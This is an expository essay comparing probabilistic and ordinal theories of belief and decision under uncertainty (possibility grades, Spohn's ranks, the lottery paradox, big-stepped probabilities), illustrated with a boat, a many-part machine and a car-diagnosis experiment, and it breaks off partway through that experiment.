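# Ordinal and probabilistic approaches to decision under uncertainty: what each can and cannot distinguish

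## Ordering, ranking and measuring uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result of each option depends on facts the agent does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats it as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as of choice, since on the usual view an agent's beliefs and desires together determine what they do.

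A formal theory of decision under uncertainty has to represent how likely the agent takes each possibility to be. The best-known approach gives every possibility a probability and every outcome a numerical utility, then multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results. But someone may be sure that a burst pipe is less likely than a wet weekend, or that a burst pipe would be a real surprise, without having a probability for either. Ordinal approaches use only orderings or coarse grades of plausibility in place of probabilities. Most of them combine grades by taking the smallest or the largest, where probability theory takes a sum. This difference explains much of what separates the two approaches, including how they treat many small chances together and how they treat a remote disaster.

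### States, acts and consequences

The standard vocabulary comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state is a way the world may be, and an event is a set of states. An act is an option open to the agent, and a consequence is what an act yields in a state. States can be coarse, because a possibility has to specify only the features that matter in the context, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains.

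The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates the scheme with a person who is deciding whether to live on a boat that may or may not be seaworthy. With utilities filled in for illustration, the decision looks like this:

| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 10 | −20 |
| Stay in the home town | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the act's consequence there. If the person gives probability 0.9 to the boat being seaworthy, life on the boat has expected utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and staying put has expected utility 0. Maximizing expected utility means choosing the boat whenever the probability of seaworthiness is above two thirds, as it is here.

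Two theorems are usually cited to explain where the utilities and probabilities come from. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from lotteries whose probabilities the agent already knows. They proved that if the agent's preferences among such lotteries obey a few axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit. If every utility in the table is multiplied by 3 and increased by 50, the boat still has the higher expected utility, now 71 to 50. Savage assumed no probabilities at the start. He used stronger axioms to derive, from preferences among acts alone, both a utility function of the same kind and a single probability function over the states.

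An agent who obeys either theorem's axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, but need not have these numbers in mind. This supports maximizing expected utility as a rule only if the axioms are good ones. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* counts this as the most compelling argument available, because the constraints on preference look so modest. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, is less impressed by the form of the argument. Theorists have since proved similar results for other measures of uncertainty, including possibility grades and ranks, each from its own axioms. The justification for each measure then depends on its axioms, and Spohn finds little discussion of which axioms a rational person ought to accept.

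### Four levels of information about likelihood

A theory distinguishes two belief states, or two acts, if it can treat them differently. For belief states, this means it can assign them different comparisons of events or recommend different choices to the people who hold them. Each distinction requires something of the person whose beliefs the theory describes, so drawing more distinctions is not always better.

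Two people look at the same boat. Both think it more likely seaworthy than not, but the first puts the probability at 0.9 and the second at 0.6. The first should move aboard, while the second should stay ashore because their expected utility from living on the boat is 6 − 8 = −2.

Both people order the events by likelihood in the same way, from least to most likely: the impossible event, "not seaworthy", "seaworthy", and the certain event. A theory that uses only this ordering therefore cannot distinguish the two people, even though they ought to choose differently.

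The two people's orderings match only because there are so few events to compare. If we add a wheel of fortune with one quarter painted red, the orderings differ, because the first person thinks an unseaworthy boat is less likely than a stop on red and the second thinks it is more likely. Finer sectors narrow the range of probabilities that fit each person's ordering. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite the limiting result, which Villegas published in 1964. On an infinite domain without atoms, where every event with nonzero probability can be split into less probable parts, two probability functions that order all events alike are the same function. Savage's axioms require this kind of richness, which is how a unique probability function can be derived from preferences that contain no numbers.

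*An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion, Provan and colleagues, 2013) argues that preferring qualitative judgments is no reason to abandon Bayesian decision theory, because its axioms assume only that people can order events and outcomes. That seems right, but there is still dispute over how many comparisons a person can make and how comparisons of simple events should extend to compound ones.

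Possibility theory has a definite answer to the second question. The person places each state on a short scale, say from 0 for impossible up to 3 for not surprising at all, and an event takes the grade of its least surprising state. With W for the set of all states, ∅ for the impossible event and Π for the grade, the axioms are:

- Π(W) is the top of the scale and Π(∅) is the bottom.
- Π(A or B) = max{Π(A), Π(B)}.

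It follows that at least one of any event and its opposite has the top grade. An event's possibility therefore does not settle how certain the event is, so the theory adds a second grade, necessity. The necessity of A is the possibility of not-A on the reversed scale, or N(A) = 1 − Π(not-A) if the scale runs from 0 to 1. If "not seaworthy" has possibility 2 on the four-step scale, "seaworthy" has possibility 3 and necessity 1, so the person is weakly certain of it. If both have possibility 3, both have necessity 0, and the person has no view either way.

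The maximum rule gives an event the grade of its most possible state. If three states a, b and c are all wholly unsurprising, the events {a} and {b, c} therefore get the same grade. A probability function that treats the three states evenly gives these events one third and two thirds, and even the ordering of events derived from that function puts {b, c} above {a}. The four levels therefore do not run in a simple order from least to most discriminating, since an ordering of events can make distinctions that possibility grades lose.

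Ranks run in the opposite direction, from 0 upwards without limit. A rank is a degree of disbelief, and a ranking function κ (kappa) assigns each event a natural number or infinity, such that:

- κ(W) = 0 and κ(∅) = ∞.
- κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}.

An event has the rank of its least surprising state. So far, a rank is a possibility grade on a different scale. In *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions*, Giang and Shenoy (2013) follow the possibility theorists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in describing a rank as the negative logarithm of a possibility. They also use a count to show how coarse this minimum rule is. Ten states form 1,023 non-empty events. A suitable probability function gives each of these events a different value, while a ranking function gives them at most ten different values in total.

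The stretching needs an interpretation to be useful, and Spohn gives one in terms of plain belief, the attitude a person expresses by simply asserting something. If κ(A) is above 0, the person takes A to be false. If κ(not-A) is above 0, the person believes A. If both are 0, the person suspends judgment. Anyone who finds this threshold too low can reserve "belief" for cases where κ(not-A) exceeds some number z. Spohn thinks this freedom matches the vagueness of the word.

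At any threshold, someone who believes A and believes B also believes that both are true. The ranks of not-A and not-B are both above the threshold, and the rank of "not-A or not-B" is the smaller of the two, so it is above the threshold as well. This does not hold if belief means probability above a cut-off. Two independent events with probability 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.81, so at a cut-off of 0.85 a person would believe that each will occur but not that both will.

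Probabilities make up the fourth level. The certain event has probability 1, and if events A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B). Here every state counts towards the total, however improbable, and it makes sense to ask how many times likelier one event is than another.

### Where the minimum rule came from

Several people independently invented the minimum rule. The economist G. L. S. Shackle was the first, in 1949, with what he called functions of potential surprise. These range from 0 for no surprise to 1 for the greatest surprise, and the surprise at "A or B" is the lesser of the surprise at A and the surprise at B. Shackle wanted an alternative to probability for uncertainties that, in his view, are not divided among hypotheses in fixed shares. Nicholas Rescher and L. Jonathan Cohen later arrived at the same structure by studying counterfactual and inductive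 reasoning.

Lotfi Zadeh proposed possibility theory in 1978 as an extension of his fuzzy logic, a logic for vague terms, and Dubois and Prade wrote a book on it in 1988. Their possibility of A is 1 minus Shackle's surprise at A. Spohn's ranking theory, which he first presented in English in 1988, grew out of work on belief revision, the study of how a consistent body of beliefs should change when new information contradicts it. Existing theories could handle one such change but not a second. Spohn introduced ranks to solve this problem, and he recounts that he noticed only later that his axiom was the same as Shackle's.

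### Conditional ranks

The remedy depends on a notion that Shackle looked for and never settled on. The conditional rank of B given A is

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A),

provided κ(A) is finite. Turned round, κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B | A). The thought behind the sum is that "A and B" can fail in two ways: A may be false, which contributes κ(A) to the disbelief, or A may be true and B false all the same, which contributes κ(B | A). Shackle considered the equivalent formula for surprise in 1961 and rejected it. Spohn suspects that he did so because he thought of surprise as merely ordinal, and subtraction makes no sense for a mere ordering.

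Suppose the would-be boat dweller commissions a survey and has these ranks:

| | Survey passes the boat | Survey fails the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Seaworthy | 0 | 1 |
| Not seaworthy | 3 | 2 |

"Not seaworthy" has rank min{3, 2} = 2, so the person believes with firmness 2 that the boat is seaworthy. "Survey fails the boat" has rank 1, and "survey passes the boat" has rank 0. If the boat fails, the rank of "not seaworthy" drops to 2 − 1 = 1, and the person still believes the boat is seaworthy, but less firmly. If it passes, the rank rises to 3 − 0 = 3, and the belief becomes firmer.

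Learning from evidence follows the same pattern. Simply conditioning the ranks on A would make A irrevocable, so Spohn's general rule has a parameter, x, for the strength of the evidence. The rule shifts the ranks within A and the ranks within not-A, preserving the distances within each set, so that A has rank 0 and not-A has rank x. A large x corresponds to a trustworthy source. If x = 0, the person ends up believing neither A nor not-A. If they believed A beforehand, this is a contraction, which means giving up a belief without adopting the contrary one.

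Subtraction is not available on a finite possibility scale, so conditioning has to be cruder. The usual rule raises the least surprising states of A to the top of the scale and leaves the other states of A where they were, which changes the distances between the two groups. *Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures (2013)* compares Spohn's updating rule with a possibilistic one and finds that they give very similar results, except that Spohn's preserves the shape of the original distribution more faithfully.

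Conditional ranks also complete a correspondence with probability, which Giang and Shenoy set out axiom by axiom:

| | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Certain event | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible event | 0 | ∞ |
| A or B, where they exclude each other | P(A) + P(B) | min{κ(A), κ(B)} |
| A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) | κ(A) + κ(B given A) |
| B given A | P(A and B) ÷ P(A) | κ(A and B) − κ(A) |

A sum of probabilities becomes a minimum of ranks, a product becomes a sum and a quotient becomes a difference. According to Spohn, this translation turns almost every theorem about probabilities into a sensible theorem about ranks. For example, by the law of total probability, the probability that the boat fails its survey is the probability that it is sound and fails plus the probability that it is unsound and fails. With the ranks above, this becomes min{0 + 1, 2 + 0} = 1, which agrees with the table.

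### From probabilities to ranks

The correspondence has a simple source. Write two small probabilities as powers of a small base, 0.1² and 0.1³. Their product is 0.1⁵, so the exponents add. Their sum is 0.011, which is still about 0.1², so the smaller exponent wins. Ranks behave like exponents. This suggests reading a rank as an order-of-magnitude probability, a probability known only by its power of a fixed small base. With base one tenth, the mapping is:

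| Probability | Rank |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 up to 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 up to 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.0001 up to 0.001 | 3 |
| 0 | ∞ |

An event gets rank k if its probability is at least 0.1ᵏ⁺¹ and below 0.1ᵏ, and probability 1 gets rank 0. These boundaries follow Henrion and colleagues. *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 2013) assigns each boundary value to the higher rank, so 0.1 gets rank 1 instead of rank 0.

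The mapping is many-to-one, so it discards differences within a band. Probabilities of 0.11 and 0.99 share rank 0, while 0.099 and 0.101, which hardly differ, get different ranks. Of the two people considering the boat, one gives seaworthiness a probability of 0.6, so both states have rank 0. The other gives it 0.9, so the unseaworthy state has probability exactly 0.1 and its rank depends on the boundary convention. Under the first convention, this person also has rank 0 for both states, and ranks cannot distinguish the two people. Under the second, this person believes the boat seaworthy with firmness 1.

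A further loss appears when events are combined. Calculating with probabilities and then mapping the result to a rank can give a different answer from combining the ranks directly. Two mutually exclusive events with probability 0.06 each have rank 1, so their union also has rank 1 by the minimum rule, but its probability is 0.12, which maps to rank 0. The error is reversed for products. Two independent events with probability 0.2 each have rank 0, so their ranks sum to 0, but their joint probability is 0.04, which maps to rank 1.

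Darwiche and Goldszmidt point out that changing the base reduces one defect but worsens another. With an extremely small base the two routes agree, but often because the ranks make few distinctions. If every probability lies between 0.05 and 0.95 and the base is below 0.05, every rank is 0 and the person believes nothing. A larger base keeps more information but reintroduces the errors.

The errors can even reverse an ordering. Giang and Shenoy take four states with probabilities 0.5185, 0.2308, 0.1538 and 0.0969, and a base of 0.2. The first two states get rank 0 and the last two get rank 1. Together, the last two have a probability of 0.2507, which is higher than the second state's 0.2308, but they are ranked as more disbelieved.

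Giang and Shenoy propose a different mapping that never reverses an order in this way. It ranks the states from the most to the least probable, raising the rank by one only after a state that is more probable than all the remaining ones together. The same four states then get ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2. This mapping also has a drawback, which is that many states can share a rank. If all states are equally probable, they all get rank 0, because no state before the last is more probable than the remaining ones together. Every state gets its own rank only if the probabilities are big-stepped, meaning that each state is more probable than all the less probable ones together.

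Spohn considers the order-of-magnitude reading helpful but also very misleading. It works perfectly only if the base is infinitely small, and then everything a person believes would have to be almost certain. Spohn writes that he would bet his life on an event that certain, but not on most of his beliefs. He holds that ranks measure belief in their own right, and he considers their relation to probabilities an open question. An objection to the mapping therefore counts against ranks as a substitute for probabilities, but has little bearing on ranks as a theory of belief.

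### Measuring ranks

If ranks are not rounded probabilities, their numerical values need some other basis, one that explains how disbelieving a proposition to degree 5 differs from disbelieving it to degree 8. One might suspect that only the order of the ranks matters and that the arithmetic of conditional ranks adds nothing.

The boat example shows otherwise. Suppose a second person's ranks match the survey table, except that "not seaworthy, survey passes" has rank 5 instead of 3. The two people order the four states the same way, and they hold the same beliefs after any single contraction. Each then gives up two beliefs in turn, first that the boat is seaworthy and then that the survey's verdict will be correct.

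The first contraction lowers both "not seaworthy" states by 2. The second lowers the two states in which the survey is wrong by 1. The first person then assigns rank 0 to all four states and has no opinions left. The second person still assigns rank 2 to an unseaworthy boat that passes, and so still believes that an unseaworthy boat would fail. Their beliefs differ after two steps because the gaps between the ranks each person assigned were different at the start.

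Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, measure ranks from what a person believes after various sequences of contractions. The method requires no bets or introspection about strength of feeling. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, sets out the steps. Single contractions determine the order of the ranks. If a person who must give up the conjunction of two beliefs gives up the first, they held the first no more firmly than the second. Sequences of contractions also show whether the person treats one proposition as a reason for or against another. These relations determine whether the gap between two ranks is at least as large as the gap between two others. The general theory of difference measurement then converts these comparisons into numerical ranks.

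The result is a ratio scale. The person's responses determine the whole ranking function up to multiplication by a positive constant, so doubling every rank changes nothing, but it is meaningful to say that one belief is held twice as firmly as another. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are less determinate because their zero is also arbitrary. Spohn compares the two because economists accepted numerical utility once von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown how preferences determine it, and he thinks ranks deserve the same consideration.

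The theorem's conditions are demanding. The person's contractions must obey certain laws. For example, the order in which someone gives up two disbeliefs in logically incompatible propositions must make no difference. There must also be many propositions, including at least six mutually exclusive ones at every finite rank that occurs. A four-state example has far too few, so the survey story can show that two ranking functions differ but cannot determine all the numbers in either.

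The unit of rank is arbitrary even when every condition holds, so one person's rank of 2 need not represent the same firmness of belief as another's. Spohn expects comparing ranks between people to be as awkward as comparing their utilities.

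## A lottery and a machine with many parts: adding up small chances

A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, so there are 1,000 states, one for each possible winning ticket, each with probability 0.001. With base one tenth, the mapping from probabilities to ranks gives every state rank 2. By the minimum rule, an event has the rank of its least surprising state, so the event that some ticket wins also gets rank 2. But this event is certain and must have rank 0 under the ranking axioms, so the translated ranks violate them. Putting boundary values in the higher rank changes the 2 to a 3, which still violates the axioms.

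Subtracting 2 from every rank fixes this by giving every ticket rank 0. Any ranking function that treats the tickets alike must also give them all rank 0, because at least one state always has that rank. A person with these ranks does not disbelieve that any given ticket will win, and so does not believe that it will lose. The ranks also do not distinguish someone who holds one ticket from someone who holds 999, since "one of my tickets wins" has rank 0 for both, although its probability is 0.001 for the first and 0.999 for the second.

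Unequal ranks are no better. If ticket 1 has rank 0 and the other 999 have rank 2, the person believes that those 999 will lose, but also that ticket 1 will win, which a fair lottery gives no reason to believe.

The difficulty depends on how finely the person divides the possibilities. The holder of ticket 1 might distinguish only two states, "my ticket wins" and "some other ticket wins". The probabilities of these states translate to ranks 2 and 0, the axioms hold, and the holder believes the ticket will lose. All 1,000 holders could reason this way about their own tickets, but no ranking function over the 1,000 original states can represent all their beliefs, because those beliefs together imply that nobody wins.

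### A machine that fails if any part fails

The next case breaks no axiom. A machine has n parts, each of which fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and the machine fails if any part does. All n parts work with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the machine fails with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The event that all parts work has rank 0. The failure of one given part has rank 2, and the failure of two given parts together has rank 2 + 2 = 4. The machine fails if any part fails, so the rank of its failure is the smallest rank among these failures, which is 2 however many parts there are.

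| Parts | Probability that the machine fails | Rank translated from that probability | Rank by the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.00996 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0 | 2 |

A person with the ranks in the last column believes that the 1,000-part machine will work, and believes it as firmly as they would for a one-part machine. But the 1,000-part machine is more likely to fail than to work. Possibility grades have the same effect.

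Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, call the underlying property negligibility. If A, B and C are mutually exclusive, and A is more plausible than B and more plausible than C, then A is also more plausible than "B or C". They grant that this looks "quite counterintuitive in probabilistic terms". Applied repeatedly, the property makes A more plausible than any number of less plausible alternatives taken together.

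With 1,000 parts, the state in which everything works has probability 0.368, and the state in which one given part fails and the rest work has probability 0.000368. The first state is therefore far more plausible than any other single state, as the ranks imply. The mistake arises when the other states are combined, because their total probability is 0.632.

If a person treats the parts alike, no assignment of ranks can represent both confidence in each part and doubt about the large machine. To represent doubt about the machine, the person must give its failure rank 0. By the minimum rule, the failure of at least one part must then have rank 0, and because the parts are treated alike, so must the failure of every other part. The person would then no longer believe of any part that it will work, although each works with probability 0.999.

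### Insuring the machine

Suppose the owner would lose 10,000 if the machine failed this year, can insure against the loss for 500, and has utility proportional to money. Without insurance, the expected loss is 10 with one part, 952 with 100 parts and 6,323 with 1,000. Insurance is worth buying once the probability of failure exceeds 0.05, which happens at 52 parts.

An owner who knows only the minimum-rule rank of failure faces the same decision for every size of machine. Never insuring leaves the 1,000-part machine uncovered, while always insuring means paying 500 to avoid an expected loss of 10 on the one-part machine. A more cautious or bolder decision rule changes the answer for all the machines at once, so it cannot set the cut-off at 52 parts or any other number.

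The insurer fares worse. A company that covers 100,000 independent one-part machines should expect about 100 claims a year. If it used ranks, the only state with rank 0 would be the one in which no machine fails, so it would believe that it will receive no claims. The probability of a year without claims is below 10⁻⁴³. The company could avoid this error by ranking the possible numbers of claims directly, but it would need probabilities to work out which numbers are unsurprising.

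### The lottery paradox

The minimum rule makes these errors, but it provides a notion of belief that high probability does not. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed the difficulty with high probability in 1961, using what is now called the lottery paradox. Suppose a person believes whatever has probability above 0.99. In the 1,000-ticket lottery, this person believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that some ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

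Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because for any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery gives each ticket a probability of losing above that threshold. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2004), in *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance*, use more than a million tickets, so that each loses with probability above 0.99999.

The machine leads to a milder version. With the same threshold of 0.99, a person believes of each of the 1,000 parts that it will work, yet thinks the machine will probably fail. These attitudes are consistent, since all the parts might work, but the person believes every premise of a valid argument and doubts its conclusion. David Makinson's preface paradox has the same form, with an author who stands by each statement in a book but expects the book to contain a mistake.

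Kyburg responded by giving up closure under conjunction, the principle that someone who believes A and believes B also believes that both are true. He called a 1970 paper on the subject "Conjunctivitis". Others, including Carl Hempel, Jaakko Hintikka and Isaac Levi, keep the principle. Dubois and colleagues defend it for "accepted beliefs", propositions that a person is ready to reason from as if they were true. Someone who reasons from A and from B, but never from both in the same argument, is not treating them as true. This seems a good reason for closure when a person is drawing conclusions from settled premises, but a weaker one when the person is deciding how much to stake on the conclusion.

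Ranks satisfy closure in the lottery because the person believes that some ticket will win but does not believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. This is consistent, but many people would readily say that their own ticket is going to lose.

### Why closure requires negligibility

Suppose accepting a proposition means having more confidence in it than in its negation. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Numerical representations of acceptance*, find that under possibility and necessity measures, anyone who accepts two propositions also accepts their conjunction, which is not generally true under probability. With possibility measures, if A is more possible than its negation, all the most plausible states lie inside A. If the same holds for B, those states lie inside both, so "A and B" is more possible than its negation.

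Dubois and colleagues also show that closure can conflict with probability. Suppose a person knows that exactly one of A, B and C is true, and thinks "A or B" more likely than C and "A or C" more likely than B. The person therefore accepts not-C and not-B. By closure, they must accept both together, which leaves only A, so they must consider A more likely than "B or C". Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for A, B and C satisfy both assumptions, at 0.7 against 0.3 each time, but they make A less likely than "B or C", at 0.4 against 0.6.

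This conclusion is a form of negligibility, the property that misleads the machine's owner. A theory that guarantees closed beliefs whatever the person learns cannot also let small chances accumulate freely. The same paper proves that a family of possibility orderings can always represent beliefs of this kind, with the person accepting any claim that every ordering in the family ranks as more possible than its opposite. A more sophisticated measure of uncertainty would not avoid the problem, although some unusual probability distributions also satisfy the requirement.

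### Thresholds that work

In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) identify when a probability threshold produces closed beliefs. A person believes whatever has a probability at or above the threshold, which is more than one half. There are finitely many states, all with positive probability. The person's beliefs are closed exactly when there is a strongest belief and each state it leaves open is more probable than all the states it excludes combined.

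To see why this is necessary, suppose the person's strongest belief, B, has probability 0.9 and leaves open a state s with probability 0.08. Then "not s" has probability 0.92 and also passes the threshold. By closure, the person should believe "B and not s", which is stronger than B, so B cannot be the strongest belief.

Flaminio and colleagues give an example with four states, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.6, the person believes that the first state obtains, and at 0.9, that one of the first two does. Both sets of beliefs are closed, but closure fails at 0.65. The person then believes that the first or third state obtains, and also that the first or fourth does, because each of these has probability 0.65. Together the two beliefs imply that the first state obtains, which the person does not believe because its probability is only 0.6.

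By their theorem, such distributions have a step, which is a state more probable than all the less probable states combined, of which there must be at least one. Without a step, a person's beliefs can be closed only if the person believes nothing uncertain. The fair lottery has no step, so closed beliefs require a threshold above 0.999, and the person then believes only that some ticket will win.

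If the strongest belief leaves n states open, its probability must be above n/(n + 1). A detective who has narrowed a case down to nine suspects, and has no stronger belief, must be more than 90% sure that one of the nine is guilty.

The result also implies that whether a person can believe a machine will work depends on how many parts it has. With 100 parts, the state in which everything works has probability 0.905, more than all the other states combined. Any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.904 gives closed beliefs, including the belief that the machine will work. At a threshold of 0.95, the person believes that each part will work but not that the machine will, so closure fails. At 693 parts, the probability that everything works drops below one half, and no threshold above 0.5 supports the belief that the machine will work. The small chances therefore affect the insurance decision from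 52 parts onwards, but do not rule out the belief that the machine will work until there are 693.

### Infinitesimal probabilities and stable beliefs

One way to defend the minimum rule is to interpret ranks as infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, and a thousand times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal. If each part had an infinitesimal probability of failing, so would the machine, and it would be correct to ignore the number of parts, as the minimum rule does.

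Treating the small chances as infinitesimal makes the arithmetic correct but changes the examples. Each part of the machine fails with probability 0.001, and the thousand lottery tickets cannot all have infinitesimal probabilities, because these would not add up to 1.

Spohn instead rejects it because it would make every belief almost certain. He thinks the lottery paradox also rules out interpreting belief as ordinary high probability, since high probability is not closed under conjunction. He recommends developing the two theories separately until someone finds a convincing account of how they are related, a policy he calls methodological separatism. The policy gives the machine's owner, who has both ranks and probabilities, no guidance on which to use when deciding about insurance.

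The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has tried to connect the two. As Flaminio and colleagues summarize his proposal, every belief must have a high probability, but a high probability is not enough. A proposition is stable if its probability stays above the threshold no matter what the person learns, as long as what they learn is consistent with the proposition and has positive probability. The person can believe a stable proposition and whatever follows from it.

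In the lottery, if the only two states are "ticket 1 wins" and "another ticket wins", the proposition that ticket 1 loses is stable. The person could learn only two things consistent with it. The certain event leaves its probability at 0.999, and the proposition itself raises it to 1. With all 1,000 states, the proposition is no longer stable, because the person could learn that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2, which would lower the probability that ticket 1 loses to one half. The only stable proposition left is that some ticket will win.

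The same person with the same evidence may therefore believe that ticket 1 will lose or suspend judgment about it, depending on how finely they divide the possibilities. Spohn finds this "partition-dependence of belief" intolerable. Ranks translated from probabilities also depend on the partition, as the holder of ticket 1 found, so Spohn does not derive ranks from probabilities. Once all 1,000 states have ranks, the minimum rule determines the rank of every coarser event, and grouping the states differently does not change any belief. But in a fair lottery with equal ranks, the holder of ticket 1 can never believe that it will lose. Whether that is better than partition-dependence depends on whether "my ticket will lose" expresses a belief or only a very high degree of confidence.

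### Big-stepped probabilities

Some probability distributions satisfy closure without infinitesimals. Dubois and colleagues give this example with five states:

| State | Probability | Total for all less probable states |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| s₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| s₃ | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| s₄ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| s₅ | 0.01 | 0 |

Each state is more probable than all the less probable states together, which makes the distribution big-stepped. A single step requires this of only one state. The difference matters when the person learns something. If belief means a probability above one half, the person at first believes s₁. If s₁ turns out false, s₂ rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 and the person believes that instead. If s₂ is also false, s₃ rises to 0.6.

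If the last four probabilities are instead 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 and 0, there are effectively four states. The person still believes s₁ at first, and the beliefs are closed. But if s₁ turns out to be false, the probabilities of the other three states become 0.35, 0.325 and 0.325. Each is probably false, although one must be true, so the person now faces a small lottery paradox.

Dubois and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for almost every other distribution. Suppose every state has positive probability, there are more than two states, and beliefs must remain closed after any discovery. Then no two states may have the same probability, except possibly the two least probable ones. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 violate this condition. The person believes that the first state does not obtain and that the second does not obtain, and each belief has probability 0.6 of being true.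 Together they imply that the third state obtains, which has probability only 0.2.

Big-stepped probabilities also agree with a purely ordinal method of comparing events. The method ignores the states that two events share, then treats the event with the most plausible remaining state as more likely.

The events {s₁, s₄, s₅} and {s₁, s₃} share s₁. The most plausible state they do not share is s₃, so the second event is more likely. The probabilities agree, at 0.66 for the second event and 0.64 for the first. Plain possibility grades would tie the two events because both contain s₁.

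The agreement holds for any pair of events. Removing the states they share subtracts the same amount from both probabilities, so it cannot change which is larger. The most probable remaining state belongs to only one event, and it is more probable than all the less probable states together, so it outweighs whatever the other event has left. A person who knows the order of the five states can therefore rank all 32 events without knowing any of the probabilities. The two approaches can still disagree about acts, because the stakes may differ between states.

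Paul Snow studied such distributions under the name "atomic bound systems". *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases* (Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, 1999) used them to interpret default rules of the form "generally, if A then B". System P, a standard set of principles for reasoning with these rules, lets a person combine "if A, generally B" and "if A, generally C" into "if A, generally both". Ernest Adams had justified these principles with infinitesimal probabilities. Big-stepped distributions justify them with ordinary probabilities, where each rule means that B has a probability above one half given A. These distributions also weaken the objection that closed beliefs must be almost certain, since the person in the example believes s₁ at a probability of only 0.6.

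The restriction is instead on the shape of the distribution. Each step down the ranking leaves less than half of the remaining probability for the states below. With eleven states and no ties, the least probable one must therefore have a probability below one in a thousand.

Dubois and Fargier also count a distribution as big-stepped if some states are equally probable, provided that each state is more probable than all the strictly less probable ones together. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 qualify. But the ordinal method ties {s₁, s₃} with {s₂}, because their most plausible unshared states are equally plausible, although the events' probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. It also ties {s₂} with {s₁}, yet ranks {s₁, s₃} as more likely than {s₁}. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, note that such ties are not transitive,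 which is why no probability function can reproduce the ordinal comparisons in these cases.

A fair lottery meets this wider definition because no ticket is less probable than another, though Dubois and Fargier leave open whether a uniform distribution is genuinely big-stepped. The ordinal method can make very few distinctions in such a lottery. It ranks tickets 1 and 2 together as more likely to include the winner than ticket 1 alone, because the first set contains the second, but it ranks ticket 1 as equal to the other 999 together.

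Dubois and colleagues conclude that closed beliefs suit situations with a normal course of events, which games of chance lack. They give the examples that planes usually do not crash and houses usually do not collapse. This is plausible for a single flight. But a traveller who believes of each flight this year that it will land safely must, by closure, believe that there will be no crash all year, even though the small chances of a crash add up over many flights, just as the small chances of failure add up over the machine's many parts.

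They also suggest that grouping states may reveal big steps that the individual states do not have. In the 100-part machine, for example, each state in which a single part fails has probability 0.000906, while the states with two or more failures total 0.0046, so the original distribution is not big-stepped. Grouping the states by number of failures gives 0.905 for none, 0.0906 for one and 0.0046 for two or more, which is big-stepped.

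With 1,000 parts, the same groups have probabilities of 0.368, 0.368 and 0.264, and none is more probable than the other two combined. Dubois and colleagues describe a general procedure that begins with the smallest set of states more probable than its complement. Here that set would contain the state in which everything works and 360 of the 1,000 states in which a single part fails, but nothing determines which 360.

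## A car that will not start: ranks and probabilities compared by experiment

The minimum rule does worst when many small chances add up, as in the lottery and the machine. It does better on problems like a car that will not start, where usually one thing has gone wrong and a mechanic mainly wants to know which part to suspect first. In 1994 two teams used this problem to measure how much worse a diagnosis gets when ranks replace probabilities.

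Henrion and colleagues began with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities for each effect given its causes. The network contains nine faults: an empty tank, a loose fan belt, and defects in the battery, alternator, starter, distributor, fuel line, fuel pump and spark plugs. Three residual causes cover anything else that could stop the engine from starting, stop it from turning over or disable the charging system. The ten findings range from those that are cheap to check, such as the fuel gauge and the lights, to expensive ones, such as the condition of the alternator.

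For each of the twelve causes, the team wrote down the most likely value of every finding. They then removed the findings one at a time, the most expensive first, until only the engine's failure to start was left. Four of the causes are also findings, and the team left each of these out of that cause's own cases because it would have given away the answer. Eight causes had ten cases each and four had nine, or 116 in all.

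### Scoring a set of suspects

The numerical method computed the probability of each cause given the findings, and its score was the probability it gave to the true cause. For the rank-based method, the team translated the network's probabilities into ranks and computed each cause's rank given the findings. The causes with the lowest rank formed the plausible set. If the true cause was among the n causes in this set, the method scored 1/n. Otherwise it scored 0.

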